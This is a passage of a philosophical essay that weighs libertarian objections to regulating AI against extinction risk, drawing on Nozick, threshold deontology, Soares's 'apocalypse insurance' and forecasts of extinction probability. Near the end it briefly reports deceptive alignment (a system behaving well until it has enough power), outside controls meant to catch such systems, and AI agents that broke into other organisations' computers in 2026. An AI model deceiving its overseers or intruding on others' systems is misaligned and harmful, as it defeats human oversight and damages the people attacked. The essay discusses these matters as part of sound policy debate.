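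The principle that the state may not use one person to save others is harder to apply to extinction, because the developer whom the state stops would have died along with everyone else. Libertarians can answer that the state may not coerce him for his own good either. But it is doubtful that a ban uses him at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* explains the idea with two cases. A surgeon who kills a healthy patient and gives his organs to five others uses that patient, since the five could not live without his body. Someone who diverts a runaway trolley away from five workers and towards one does not use the one, because the five would be just as safe if he had never been there. A ban on building superintelligence is like the trolley case, because people would be just as safe if the developer did not exist. Forcing AI engineers to do safety research, however,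 would use their labour and talents without their consent. The ban still interferes with the developer's property, and a libertarian can object to that separately.

Nozick never settled whether side constraints hold when everyone's life is at stake. In a footnote he asked whether people may violate them "to avoid catastrophic moral horror", a question he hoped "largely to avoid". Huemer thinks Nozick comes close there to retracting the absolutism of the rest of the book. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) finds a flaw in the main text as well, an "illicit slide" from "to some extent" to "entirely". If this is right, Nozick showed that people's separateness limits what others may do to them for the general good, but not that this limit has no exceptions.

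Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State*, imagines a Professor Evil who designs a machine that would destroy reality at the press of a button. Warren reports that believers in natural rights disagree about whether to make an exception for him. He then describes a version of natural rights with three exceptions: for people who cannot consent but would, for imminent moral catastrophe, and for crossing one boundary to prevent the crossing of another. Warren is sceptical of the first and third but raises no such doubt about catastrophe, even though he argues that believers in natural rights should doubt whether any state is justified.

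An opponent of AI regulation could accept Warren's exception and still reject a licensing agency, because a research programme is not an imminent attack. Stopping one man once also requires much less authority than setting up a permanent office to decide which researchers are dangerous.

The law professor Sasha Volokh takes a harder line in *Asteroid defense and libertarianism* (2011). Volokh thinks the state may violate rights to some degree, for instance by taxing people to fund police and courts, if this protects rights to a greater degree. But an asteroid is not a person and violates nobody's rights, so it may be wrong to tax people to deflect one. The tax would be legitimate if news of the asteroid would set off looting, since looters do violate rights, but it might not be if the public never found out. Volokh admits being uncomfortable with this conclusion and is open to persuasion.

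The view is consistent, though few people will share it. It also gives opponents of AI regulation less support than one might expect. Unlike asteroids, AI systems are built by people, and a company whose product killed everyone would have violated rights far more severely than any tax could. Under Volokh's own principle, the state could therefore coerce people to prevent such a disaster. It remains an open question whether a company violates anyone's rights merely by creating a risk of one, which Nozick treated separately.

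### Thresholds

Many people think that a somewhat better outcome doesn't justify violating someone's rights, but would violate them to prevent the end of the world. Philosophers call this position threshold deontology. Deontology is the family of moral views on which some acts are wrong even if they would have the best results. Threshold deontologists believe such acts are wrong until the stakes are high enough. In *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000), Larry Alexander describes the version that Michael Moore defended in 1989. Nobody may torture an innocent person to save two or three others, but torture becomes permissible or even obligatory if it would save enough people.

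The alternative is absolutism, whose motto is a Latin proverb that Immanuel Kant endorsed, "do justice though the world perish". In an extinction, the world would literally perish. But when Kant put the proverb into German, he wrote that justice should reign even if all the rogues in the world perished. An absolutist may well be willing to let the innocent perish too, but Kant's version doesn't go that far.

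Alexander objects that any threshold is arbitrary. If torture is wrong to save 900 lives and right to save 1,000, there should be a reason the line falls there, and the idea of a right doesn't seem to provide one. A threshold also has strange results. Suppose it is 1,000 and 999 people are in danger. Someone could make it permissible to kill an innocent man to save them all by dragging one more person into danger. Sanchez adds that once a believer in rights allows torture to save 1,000 people, it looks as if he had been weighing lives all along and had merely given torture a very large weight, which critics can then dispute.

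Defenders have replied in several ways. Sanchez suggests that people sometimes choose a standard of comparison before they compare their options, as they do in major decisions about how to live, so an exception for extreme cases need not make every case a matter of adding up consequences. Heidi Hurd argues in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) that the same principle applies below and above the threshold, which is that the most stringent obligation prevails. Cook, in a thesis on moderate deontology, proposes setting the threshold by democratic appeal to common moral intuitions. This proposal will not attract libertarians, who see rights partly as protection against what most people feel.

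For AI, exactly where the threshold lies matters less than Alexander's objection suggests, because eight billion deaths exceed any threshold that a threshold deontologist is likely to accept. The objection is stronger when extinction is only possible. A one in a thousand chance of killing everyone is equivalent, on average, to eight million deaths, and a threshold deontologist has to decide whether to treat that risk like eight million certain deaths.

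The seriousness of the wrong the state would commit also matters. The philosophical examples mostly involve killing and torture. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the sliding scale version, a lesser wrong has a lower threshold. Making a company write a safety plan is a very small wrong, if it is one at all, so a modest danger could justify it. Only a much greater danger could justify the 20-year prison terms in the Sanders-Casar bill.

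### What Henry and Franklin were talking about

Outside philosophy, people who put liberty first tend to quote two eighteenth-century Americans. Patrick Henry is supposed to have said "give me liberty or give me death" on March 23, 1775, when he urged a convention in Richmond, Virginia, to raise a militia against Britain. The text comes from William Wirt's 1817 biography of Henry, which relied on the memories of people who had been there.

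In Wirt's version of the speech, Henry says that he does not know what course others may take before he says "as for me". A person may choose death over submission for himself, and libertarians are right to respect that. But someone who accepts a risk of extinction in the name of liberty accepts it for everybody, including children and people in countries that have no AI industry. And if Henry had died in the war, other Virginians could still have enjoyed the freedom he died for, whereas extinction would leave nobody to be free.

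In fairness to Henry's admirers, he was also asking for a war, and wars kill people who did not choose them. Regulation also binds people without their consent. But a programmer who would rather take his chances is still alive to campaign for the law's repeal, while someone who wanted the law and died for lack of it has no remedy.

Benjamin Franklin's line about giving up "essential Liberty" for "a little temporary Safety", which some libertarians quote against regulators, was written in defence of a legislature's power to tax. In 1755 the Pennsylvania Assembly wanted to tax the lands of the Penn family, who owned the colony, to help pay for the defence of its frontier in the French and Indian War. The governor, who answered to the Penns, refused. Franklin's words appear in the Assembly's reply to him, and the Mountain States Policy Center explains in *Ben Franklin and the "essential Liberty"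 of taxation* that the liberty in question was the right to levy a property tax. Franklin may have meant his verb "purchase" almost literally, since the Assembly could have had money for defence by giving up its claim to tax the Penns.

Franklin used the line again shortly before the Revolution, in something closer to its modern sense, when Parliament claimed the right to alter the charter and laws of Massachusetts. According to Liberty Fund, he answered that the colony "must suffer all the hazards and mischiefs of war" rather than allow it, and repeated his remark about liberty and safety. His concern therefore went beyond property taxes, but he was still talking about a war that most colonists could expect to survive. The remark itself condemns people who give up an *essential* liberty for *a little temporary* safety. Whether the freedom to train a superintelligence is essential is open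 to argument, but the survival of humanity is much more than a little temporary safety.

### Whether an unfree future could be worse than none

Libertarians have a better argument than either quotation. They can argue from the fear of lock-in that a future in which people suffer under a tyranny they can never remove might be worse than no future at all.

The precondition argument cannot answer this, because it treats survival only as a means to liberty. For someone who values only liberty, a completely and permanently unfree humanity scores zero, the same as an extinct one. The first rule in the table passed with 0.9025 against 0.90, but it would fail if it raised survivors' chance of ending up in such a tyranny from zero to more than about one in 360. If the tyranny is as bad as full liberty is good, and therefore scores minus one, a chance of about one in 740 is enough.

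A rule that does much more for survival can pass with a much larger risk of permanent tyranny. If it takes the same 5 percent of liberty but raises the chance of survival from 50 to 90 percent, it passes as long as that risk is below about 41 percent, or about 20 percent if tyranny scores minus one. The argument is therefore strongest against rules that would do little to prevent extinction. The likelihood of such a tyranny depends on how governments would use their power over AI.

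The claim that an unfree future would be *worse* than extinction needs further assumptions. Lack of liberty alone only reduces the future's value to zero, the same as extinction. For the future to be worse than that, the tyranny must also make people suffer terribly, or living under someone else's absolute power must be so bad in itself that it outweighs everything good in a life. History gives some reason to doubt the second assumption. Most people in slavery and in prison camps tried to stay alive and found things to live for, such as their children, their friends and their faith. But many also hoped to be free one day, and a permanent tyranny would take that hope away.

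The argument also assumes that no comparable tyranny would arise without regulation. But a company or government that alone controlled a superintelligence could make its power permanent too, so the risk of tyranny counts against regulation only to the extent that regulation increases it.

Somebody has to choose between permanent tyranny and extinction on behalf of everyone else. Mill thought that a person could not validly sell himself into slavery, because freedom does not include being "free not to be free". Accepting a tyranny that nobody could ever remove would be like making that contract for people not yet born. Accepting extinction to avoid the tyranny would also decide for them, and some of them might have preferred to live.

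## May a developer expose everyone else to a risk of death?

A libertarian can object to dangerous AI without ranking survival above liberty. If people own their bodies, nobody may risk their lives without their consent. A company that builds a system that might kill everyone risks about eight billion lives, and hardly any of those people have consented. On this view, the company is the aggressor, and a government that stops it is protecting rights, the one job most libertarians allow a state.

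After the attacks of September 11, 2001, politicians talked about balancing liberty and security, as if each citizen gave up a little liberty to get more security. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron asked whose liberty they were trading for whose security. The people who lost the most liberty, such as foreign and Muslim residents, mostly belonged to a minority, while the majority got most of the reassurance.

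With AI, who loses liberty and who gains safety depends on the law. A ban on training the largest models would take liberty mainly from a few companies and their staff, while any safety it produced would go to everyone. Without a ban, those companies keep their liberty and everyone else shares the danger. But a law that let officials inspect private computers would take liberty from everybody, which is closer to the trade the politicians described. Nozick asked his fellow libertarians a similar question in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974): "Why should some have to bear the costs of others' freedom?"

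Some people have arguably accepted the risk. Workers in dangerous jobs earn higher wages, which in a sense pay them for the danger, and an AI engineer who fears disaster can take the salary or leave. *Imposed Risk Controversies* (1982), an article in the Cato Institute's journal about hazards such as nuclear reactors and dams, starts from the question of whether someone has accepted a risk or had it imposed on them. A farmer in Bolivia who has never used a chatbot has clearly not accepted the risk from AI. A customer who pays for AI every month is a slightly harder case, but buying today's product doesn't mean agreeing to whatever the company builds with the money.

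### Nozick's rules for risky acts

Nozick thought of rights as a boundary around each person, which others cross if they hit her or take her car without her consent. In the fourth chapter of his book, he works out what people may do about acts that cross a boundary, and then about acts that only risk crossing one.

He first asks why the law shouldn't allow any crossing, as long as the person responsible pays full compensation, meaning enough to leave the victim no worse off. One reason is that the price would be unfair. Suppose Bill would pay up to $500 to use Ann's field, and Ann would accept as little as $100. If they bargain, they will probably settle somewhere in between. But if Bill may use the field and compensate her afterwards, he pays $100 and keeps the whole gain.

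Nozick's more original reason is fear. A man who hears that someone slipped, broke an arm and collected $2,000 may think it a good bargain. But if a stranger tells him, "I might break your arm next month, and I'll pay you $2,000 if I do," he will spend the month afraid. Some crossings don't cause this fear, such as when someone knows that others may take his car for a while and will pay in full for the trouble. When an act does frighten people, compensating the victims isn't enough, because those who were afraid but escaped get nothing. So others may ban such acts outright. Nozick adds that if money can't make up for an injury, a rule that allows the injury on condition of full payment is in effect a ban.

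Yet he did not want to ban every crossing that lacks consent, because a ban would punish careful people for accidents. It is also sometimes impossible to find the people affected and ask them, or doing so would cost more than the act is worth. He therefore allowed useful acts that frighten nobody, if the person who does them compensates those affected afterwards.

Risk makes all this harder, since a risky act may never cross anyone's boundary. Nozick considers multiplying each harm by its probability, and counting an act as a violation when the result exceeds some fixed amount. But the natural-rights tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights. If the line is at a penny's worth of harm, and a life is worth a million dollars, any chance of death above one in a hundred million is over the line. Nozick could not think of a principled place to put it, and was left with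 three policies for a risky act:

1. Ban it, and punish anyone who does it even if no harm results.
2. Allow it if the person who does it compensates those who actually suffer harm.
3. Allow it if that person compensates everyone who bears the risk, whether or not they suffer harm.

Paying only the victims is much simpler and works for dented cars, but it works badly for deaths. Nozick suggests the next best thing might be to pay everyone who bears the risk. He also imagines a market in which a company buys many people's rights to collect damages for their own deaths. In an extinction the company's owners would die too, so nobody would have a reason to buy these rights.

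A ban can also be unfair to the people it restrains. Nozick's example is an epileptic who might drive all his life without hurting anyone. Others may protect themselves by forbidding him to drive, but in a society that depends on cars this puts him at a serious disadvantage, so they must compensate him, for instance by paying for taxis. Nozick calls this the principle of compensation, but it doesn't apply to every ban. I owe nothing to a man I stop from playing Russian roulette on me, and neighbours who prevent a manufacturer from using a risky but efficient process don't owe him his lost profits. Nearly everyone drives, so the epileptic falls behind other people, whereas the manufacturer loses only his most profitable option and can still earn a living as others do.

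A company that wants to build superintelligence is in much the same position as the manufacturer. It could keep selling its existing models, and its engineers could find other well-paid work, so Nozick's principle would let the public stop it without compensation. The public wouldn't have to buy the company out first, either. Nozick thinks that if you pay someone merely to stop endangering you, you gain nothing you wouldn't have had if that person had never existed, so the most you could owe is compensation for a real disadvantage. But if a government took powerful chips away from students, hospitals and small firms because those chips might contribute to a dangerous system, it would be restricting ordinary activities, and the principle would require it to compensate them.

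Nozick even allows people to forbid some practices whose risk is unknown. He was writing about private justice, where a man might decide whom to punish by reading tea leaves. As Warren explains, Nozick's protection agency may shield its clients from any procedure if it has too little information to tell whether it is reliable. If the same rule held for AI, developers would have to show that their systems were safe, even if nobody had shown that they were dangerous.

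Many libertarians think Nozick conceded too much here. The economist Murray Rothbard, who wanted no state at all, replied in 1977 that if fear of someone's "risky" activities can justify force, "then any tyranny becomes justified". Warren largely agrees. He would judge by whether someone has begun an aggressive action, rather than by how likely harm is. People may stop an armed robber who is trying to enter their home, but they may not break up a group of known robbers who have met for pizza, even though the meeting makes a robbery more likely. Training an AI model looks more like meeting for pizza than breaking in, since nobody at the company means to attack anyone.

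However, Warren admits in a footnote that his test would not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous science experiments, and AI companies are accused of something like the latter. A libertarian who adopts the test must either leave drunk drivers alone until they hit someone or find another reason to stop them, and that reason may also apply to AI. Suppose a man stacks dynamite against his neighbour's wall, on his own side of the property line. He has touched nobody and intends no harm, but few people would make the neighbour wait until he lit a match before stopping him. The neighbour is justified because any reasonable person would see the danger, but reasonable people do not yet agree about the danger of AI.

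### The paralysis problem

Almost everything people do puts others at some small risk, so if risk by itself violates rights, nobody may drive, fly or light a stove. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem.

Railton (1985), in *Locke, Stock, and Peril*, pressed this objection against theories of natural rights descended from Locke. He argues that these theories, which people usually associate with governments that leave business alone, look quite different when applied to pollution. In one of his examples, a gardener sprays his lettuce with insecticide, which drifts next door and gives the neighbour a nervous disorder. Railton thinks that on Locke's view the gardener has wronged the neighbour even if he could not have foreseen the harm. *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem* argues that, on this view, nobody could light a fire without the consent of everyone it might affect.

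In *Are Self-Ownership Rights Paralyzing?*, Badhwar (2018) replies on libertarians' behalf that a person violates someone's rights only by harming them intentionally, negligently or in a way that could have been foreseen and avoided. If the wind blows her into your house, for example, she hasn't violated your rights. She also argues that rights would be worthless if people could never use them without violating somebody else's, so the small, unavoidable side effects of ordinary life cannot count as violations. She takes this partly from the philosopher Eric Mack, who thinks rights must leave people "elbow room", for instance to burn leaves in the garden.

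This defence works for gardeners but does little for AI companies. Extinction is not a minor annoyance, and the heads of three leading companies can hardly call it unforeseeable, since they signed a public statement about it in 2023. The companies could still rely on Rothbard, who held, as Badhwar notes, that an activity violates rights only if people know that it causes harm. On his view, the law should leave an activity alone until there is proof of harm, even if it later turns out to have been harmful. That may be tolerable for a pesticide, but proof that AI causes extinction would come too late to save anyone.

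Zwolinski (2014), in *Libertarianism and Pollution*, examines how Nozick, Rothbard and Mack each tried to escape the problem. He concludes that none of them entirely succeeds, though all three aim at something like "live and let live". McKerlie, in *Rights and Risk*, is more pessimistic. He believes that Nozick's own argument about risk can be answered, but that moral views based on rights, by their nature, can't deal with risk satisfactorily.

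The simplest solution is to set a probability threshold, so that people have a right against high risks but not against low ones. Smith (2024) gives a counterexample in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*. Suppose the threshold is one in 500,000. Someone puts a single bullet into one of 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder and fires at a sleeping man's head. The chance of killing him is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold, yet it would surely be right to stop the shooter by force and to punish him afterwards.

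A threshold also gives the wrong answer when many people share a risk. Smith describes a man disposing of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond, his one neighbour has a one in a thousand chance of harm. If he dumps it in a river, each of a million people downstream has a one in a million chance, and the chance that it harms at least one of them is more than 60 percent. If the threshold is between one in a million and one in a thousand, only dumping it in the pond violates a right, so the man seems to do better by choosing the river.

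A 10 percent risk of extinction exceeds any threshold that protects people at all. But suppose the risk is one in a million. A threshold that permits imposing that risk on one person also permits imposing it on all eight billion, because it applies to each person separately. The expected toll would be 8,000 deaths. A theory of rights that treats risking one life the same as risking everyone's leaves out most of what worries people about AI.

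Smith's solution is to also judge a risk by how abnormal things would have to be for the harm to happen. If a toaster burns down the house next door, something has gone wrong that needs explaining, such as a faulty wire, but a loaded revolver that fires when someone pulls the trigger is working normally. On this view, playing roulette with 100,000 revolvers violates the man's rights, while making toast does not. Applied to AI, the test depends on how the harm would come about. MIRI thinks that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill people in the ordinary course of pursuing its goals, while many critics think it could do so only through a strange chain of failures. If MIRI is right, developers are closer to the person pulling the trigger, even if the odds of disaster are quite low.

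Another response is to accept that every risk infringes a right but deny that infringing a right is always wrong. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, gives the example of someone who needs a drug to stay alive and takes a little from an absent neighbour's large supply. He infringes the neighbour's property right and should pay for the drug, but he is allowed to take it. In general, the greater the burden on the person whose right is at stake, the more good the act must do to be permissible. The driver's pleasure justifies the small risk that a Sunday drive imposes on others, but normally no amount of good would justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation.

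Smith objects that this makes rights too weak if a wish for toast can outweigh them. It also gives AI companies an argument, since they can point to the diseases their systems might cure. On McCarthy's account, those possible cures count in the companies' favour, and people would have to weigh them against the danger. This approach would suit a consequentialist libertarian better than one who treats rights as side constraints.

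Reciprocity may be the most natural answer to the problem of driving. The legal scholar Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to let each other impose normal risks of death, such as those from driving, because each gains the freedom to do the same. Nozick saw some merit in this, but noticed that it is unfair to a child who dies in an accident before being old enough to drive.

A handful of companies building superintelligence would impose a risk of death on the rest of humanity, which has no comparable risk to impose in return. The companies could answer that people share the benefits even if they take no part in the activity, as passengers benefit from airlines, but passengers choose to fly. People on the ground don't choose the risk that a plane will hit them, but that risk is far smaller than the one many AI researchers expect from superintelligence.

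### Apocalypse insurance

If reciprocity doesn't justify the risk, the developer could compensate the people exposed to it. Nozick proposed this for pollution. He thought a noisy airport should stay open only if its passengers would be willing to cover the losses of the people living nearby, and that the passengers should then actually do so. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, has applied the same idea to AI, calling it "apocalypse insurance".

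Soares starts by noting that people can cause more damage than they can pay for. Suppose each of a hundred people has a 1 percent chance of causing damage worth ten times what he owns. None of them could pay alone, but if each put about a tenth of his wealth into a common fund, it would cover the one accident they should expect. Someone who takes the risk without such insurance keeps the profit if all goes well and leaves the loss to others if it doesn't. Soares regards this as a kind of theft and thinks anyone who believes in free markets should treat it that way.

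Insurance against extinction would cost almost nothing, because nobody would be left to collect. Soares would therefore let developers take the risk only if they first pay everyone it endangers. This is Nozick's policy of compensating everyone who bears a risk.

In the discussion that followed, one commenter tried to calculate the bill. The commenter valued the world at 20 times gross world product, the value of everything people produce in a year, and multiplied the result by a 0.38 percent chance of an AI catastrophe before 2100, an estimate from forecasters with strong records. If gross world product is about $105 trillion, the world is worth $2,100 trillion, and 0.38 percent of that is about $8 trillion. Spread over 77 equal yearly payments without interest, that is roughly $100 billion a year, or $13 for each person on earth.

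Soares thinks the risk is much higher. He cites a survey in which 93 percent of people working on the problem saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would destroy a large part of the future's value. At a 10 percent risk, the bill rises about 26-fold to $2.7 trillion a year, which is more than any company's annual revenue.

The $2,100 trillion covers only what the economy produces, about $260,000 for each of eight billion people. It still leaves out the value of human life. The table shows the result of adding $1 million per life, a figure chosen only for illustration.

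| Risk before 2100 | What the sum counts | Total owed | Yearly bill | Yearly payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | Output only | $8 trillion | $104 billion | $13 |
| 0.38% | Output and lives | $38 trillion | $500 billion | $62 |
| 10% | Output only | $210 trillion | $2.7 trillion | $340 |
| 10% | Output and lives | $1,010 trillion | $13 trillion | $1,640 |

The last bill is about an eighth of everything the world produces. A developer who had to pay it would stop, which is what Soares wants. But a group of rich companies might be able to pay the lowest bill and carry on.

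The same arithmetic gives strange results for very small risks. As the commenter pointed out, anyone with a one in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe about $1 million a year. A biologist with a one in 25 billion chance would still owe about $1,000. The paralysis problem therefore returns, this time through charges. It may be fair to charge people for tiny chances of such an enormous loss, but nobody could measure those chances, and a hostile official could ruin almost any scientist by assigning them one.

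### Whether anyone could pay

The probability is hard enough to measure for AI itself, because actuaries have no past extinctions by AI from which to calculate a rate, and experts who rely on judgment disagree enormously. Soares suggests that betting markets could be used to estimate it, if people staked enough real money on them. A person who bets on extinction can never collect, so the market would need a special design. For example, people who expect disaster could get money now and repay it with interest if the world survives, but few people would trust them to keep enough money to repay it.

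A strict libertarian would object that when the probability is uncertain, somebody has to choose a figure. Charging companies for the risk would punish them for harm they have not done, based on a number that a court or legislature picked, and officials could use the same power against other activities. Soares grants that he and an insurer might not agree on the number. But his argument holds as long as the risk is roughly what most people who study it believe, because the charge would then be far more than companies could pay.

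People could also refuse to sell. One commenter would accept a 16 percent chance of death for $1 million, but said no sum would be enough if they already had $50 million. If companies need everyone's agreement, one such person can stop them all. Soares's principle implies that they should stop, just as a buyer has no right to a house whose owner won't sell. But the same principle would also let one person ground every aeroplane that flies over their house.

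A government could get round the veto by setting the price itself, but then payment would no longer show that anyone had agreed. The legal scholar Randy Barnett made this objection to Nozick in 1977. As Warren quotes him, paying the agreed price makes an exchange permissible, but compensation "does not make an aggression permissible". Apocalypse insurance therefore amounts to a ban if anyone may refuse, and if nobody may, it lets companies buy permission to risk people's lives from a government that doesn't own those lives. In either case, somebody else must decide for children. Soares leaves open what, if anything, developers would owe to people who will never be born if the world ends.

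Companies might offer to pay their premiums in shares of future wealth. Suppose OpenAI announced that, if it built a superintelligence, it would keep 10 percent of the universe and give humanity the rest. To pay its premium, it could lower its own share to 9 percent. That extra 1 percent might be worth far more than $100 billion a year, but OpenAI would only have changed a promise about wealth that doesn't exist yet, and people today would be in as much danger as before.

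Soares anticipated this. He would let developers pay partly out of the value their technology creates, but he doubts that the future is theirs to give away. A company can't compensate me for a risk to my life with something that was already mine. He also suggests counting only what the company itself adds. If a more careful group would have built the same technology a few years later, the first company can pay only out of the value of having it those few years sooner. This is a strong reply, though it makes the calculation even harder. Promised shares also pay out only if things go well, and a woman of ninety who would bear the risk this year might never receive any of the reward.

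Critics of the scheme also fairly object that, if it gives no weight to promised future benefits, the premium might prevent someone from building a system with a 0.38 percent chance of destroying the world and a 99 percent chance of making it permanently wonderful. Many people would take that gamble for themselves, but the difficulty for libertarians is that they would also be taking it for everyone else.

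The objection that worries libertarians most is that people could use the same reasoning against any freedom they dislike. An externality is a harm that an activity does to people who are not party to it, and a determined opponent can find one in almost any activity. One critic imagined a government that bans gay sex because God might punish the city with a hurricane, or hamburgers because cattle warm the climate.

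Another participant answered that these cases differ. Someone who litters can admit that the litter harms wildlife and still refuse to pay for cleaning it up, whereas the man accused of causing a hurricane denies that he caused it. Where people dispute the facts, a free society needs courts that can settle them and that people respect even when they lose. The distinction is sound, but developers who think the danger from AI is imaginary also deny the causal claim, so it takes evidence to show that their case differs from that of the man accused of the hurricane. There is far more evidence that AI systems can escape control than that God sends hurricanes, but whether they could kill everyone is still in dispute.

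Soares admits that he has not worked out a full scheme and does not expect anyone to adopt one. He defends the principle behind it, that a person who can't pay for the risks he imposes is taking something from others without their consent. By that principle, a society that let companies build AI as they do now would be making a serious mistake, even by the standards of people who want very little government. I think this part of his argument survives the objections. They show how hard it is to price the risks, but that difficulty doesn't entitle a company to impose them without paying.

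The principle does not cover every harm AI might cause. Machines could slowly become better than humans at every job and buy up the world's land and energy in fair exchanges, until people had nothing left. No one would have violated anybody's rights, so a strict libertarian could not object. Defenders reply that people could keep their land and rent it out, or own shares in AI companies. Others doubt that people would keep their property for long if machines could persuade them to sell it.

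### How far the danger reaches

Soares would rather avoid using the state. He would prefer that nobody trade with AI companies that refuse to pay. Because he doubts that people could organise this, he calls on governments, as a last resort, to enforce a worldwide shutdown of advanced AI development. He is not confident that they will succeed.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also starts from a general preference for leaving people alone, offers a rule for which governments, if any, should act. If a product endangers only customers who understand the risk, it is normally a matter between them and the company. If it may kill someone standing nearby, as cigarette smoke can, different cities or countries can try different laws, and people can decide where to live. If it kills people on the other side of the planet, governments should deal with it through negotiations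 and treaties.

The rule explains why a common libertarian reply fails for superintelligence. Some libertarians say that a person who doesn't want an aeroplane to crash into his house should move somewhere safer. That advice is a little harsh but possible to follow, whereas nobody can move away from a system that might kill everyone on earth. Yudkowsky gives the example that if data centres were legal only in Iceland, a superintelligence built there could still kill people in countries that had banned it. He therefore wants the expensive chips that developers use for advanced AI kept in a limited number of data centres under international supervision.

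Many libertarians could accept the rule, since it leaves most products alone and prefers local laws to distant ones. But local laws are easier to tolerate because people who hate them can leave, and a worldwide treaty removes that option, a drawback Yudkowsky does not dwell on. The rule also considers only how far a danger reaches, not how likely it is. Many things have some remote chance of killing people on another continent, including virus research and burning coal, and treaties for all of them would leave very little to local choice or the market. Someone who thinks superintelligence is no more likely than a new toaster to kill people in other countries could accept the rule and still see no need for a treaty.

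## How probable must extinction be before coercion is justified?

Few libertarians would defend a company that was clearly about to kill everyone. Most of those who oppose AI regulation think the danger is too speculative to justify force. When Steven Greenhut read that a researcher at Anthropic put the chance of extinction above 10 percent, he wrote in Reason, "I'm not sure how he calculated those odds". The complaint is fair, and for a consequentialist libertarian, whether coercion is justified depends largely on those odds.

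### The case that the danger is exaggerated

Predictions of the end of the world have been common, and so far all have been wrong. Marc Hyden's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (R Street Institute, 2026) starts with the Mayan calendar, which supposedly set the date as December 21, 2012. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank that studies security, gives the example of the New Republic, which wrote in 1964 that the world had entered an age of famine, but an age of obesity followed.

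In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) quotes Hans Morgenthau, an eminent scholar of international relations, who declared in 1979 that the world was heading for a nuclear war that nothing could prevent. Mueller thinks today's alarmists are more guarded. Someone who forecasts a 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade can claim to have been 90 percent right if everybody is still alive at the end of it.

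This record is a good reason to distrust confident prophets, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. It could never include a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would survive to record one. Some of the lesser disasters also failed to happen partly because people took the warnings seriously. Plant breeders developed much higher-yielding wheat and rice, and the American and Soviet governments signed treaties that limited their weapons. Libertarians can credit the new crops to innovation, but the treaties look more like regulation. Mueller himself endorses a New York Times editorial which argued that "Human society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to", a hopeful claim but hardly a reason to leave AI alone.

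A more careful argument starts from the base rate, meaning how often something has happened before. Humans have survived for about 300,000 years. If the risk of extinction had been one in 100,000 every year, they would have had only about a 5 percent chance of lasting that long, so the true risk was probably lower. But this estimate covers only dangers that were present all that time, such as asteroids and volcanoes, so it can't show that a new danger such as AI is unlikely to cause extinction.

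Forecasters estimating the risk from a new danger have to choose which past events to compare it with. If superintelligence is like earlier inventions, none of which killed everyone, the risk seems low. If it is closer to the arrival of a more intelligent species, the risk seems much higher, since humans have driven many other species to extinction. Neither comparison is obviously right.

The law professor John McGinnis argued in *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022) that the existential risks of AI were neither imminent nor probable, and that this made it even harder for regulators to tell which research was dangerous. They would hold back useful work without knowing whether they had prevented any harm. He preferred to subsidise AI that poses no existential threat, which would also teach people more about the dangers, though a strict libertarian would object to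 the taxes. McGinnis was writing before ChatGPT, and his claim about imminence now looks weaker than the rest of his argument. In September 2026 OpenAI's president thought a model the company was already releasing might count as AGI. People still disagree about whether the danger is probable.

Other critics complain that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects the idea that humanity might be gone by 2030. He grants that AI carries many real risks, but thinks the constant focus on doomsday has made matters worse. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found little evidence of such a distraction. For example, critics blame the warnings for hype and investment, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both. One of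 the paper's writers works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, but the argument doesn't depend on his authority. The complaint does little to help libertarians, because many who make it want more regulation of present harms.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more detailed case in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say that by far the most speculative risk they consider is catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI acts against the intentions of its developers or users and causes a disaster. By speculative they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. The uncertainty about the asteroid YR4 was similar. In early 2025 astronomers gave it about a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, but it was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled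 the question. No amount of measurement could settle whether there will be a nuclear war in the next ten years.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt the danger because of how organisations adopt technology. In one well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible seizes all the world's resources. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would have given such a system any power. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it. A cleverer system might behave well until it had enough power to do as it liked, which researchers call deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can look inside a system and use other AI systems to catch it lying, and that cybersecurity, financial controls and human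 approval of important decisions protect people even if a model goes wrong.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) explains that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. It also warns that readers who accepted its thesis because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them may have misunderstood it. Impressive new models therefore don't refute the thesis by themselves.

In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. These intrusions are a harder case for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because the agents got into a position to do harm without failing the early tests it relies on. But people noticed the intrusions and survived them, as one would expect if defences outside the model limit the damage.

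The asteroid comparison is also flawed because astronomers could wait for better data without increasing the danger, whereas some of the evidence about superintelligence may become available only when somebody builds one. A risk that is speculative in this sense also need not be small, and astronomers took the 2 percent seriously until they could rule it out.

### What the estimates are worth

The best-known low estimate comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. For several months, 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests, debated humanity's future with 80 experts. Their views barely converged. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent, while the AI experts' was 3 percent.

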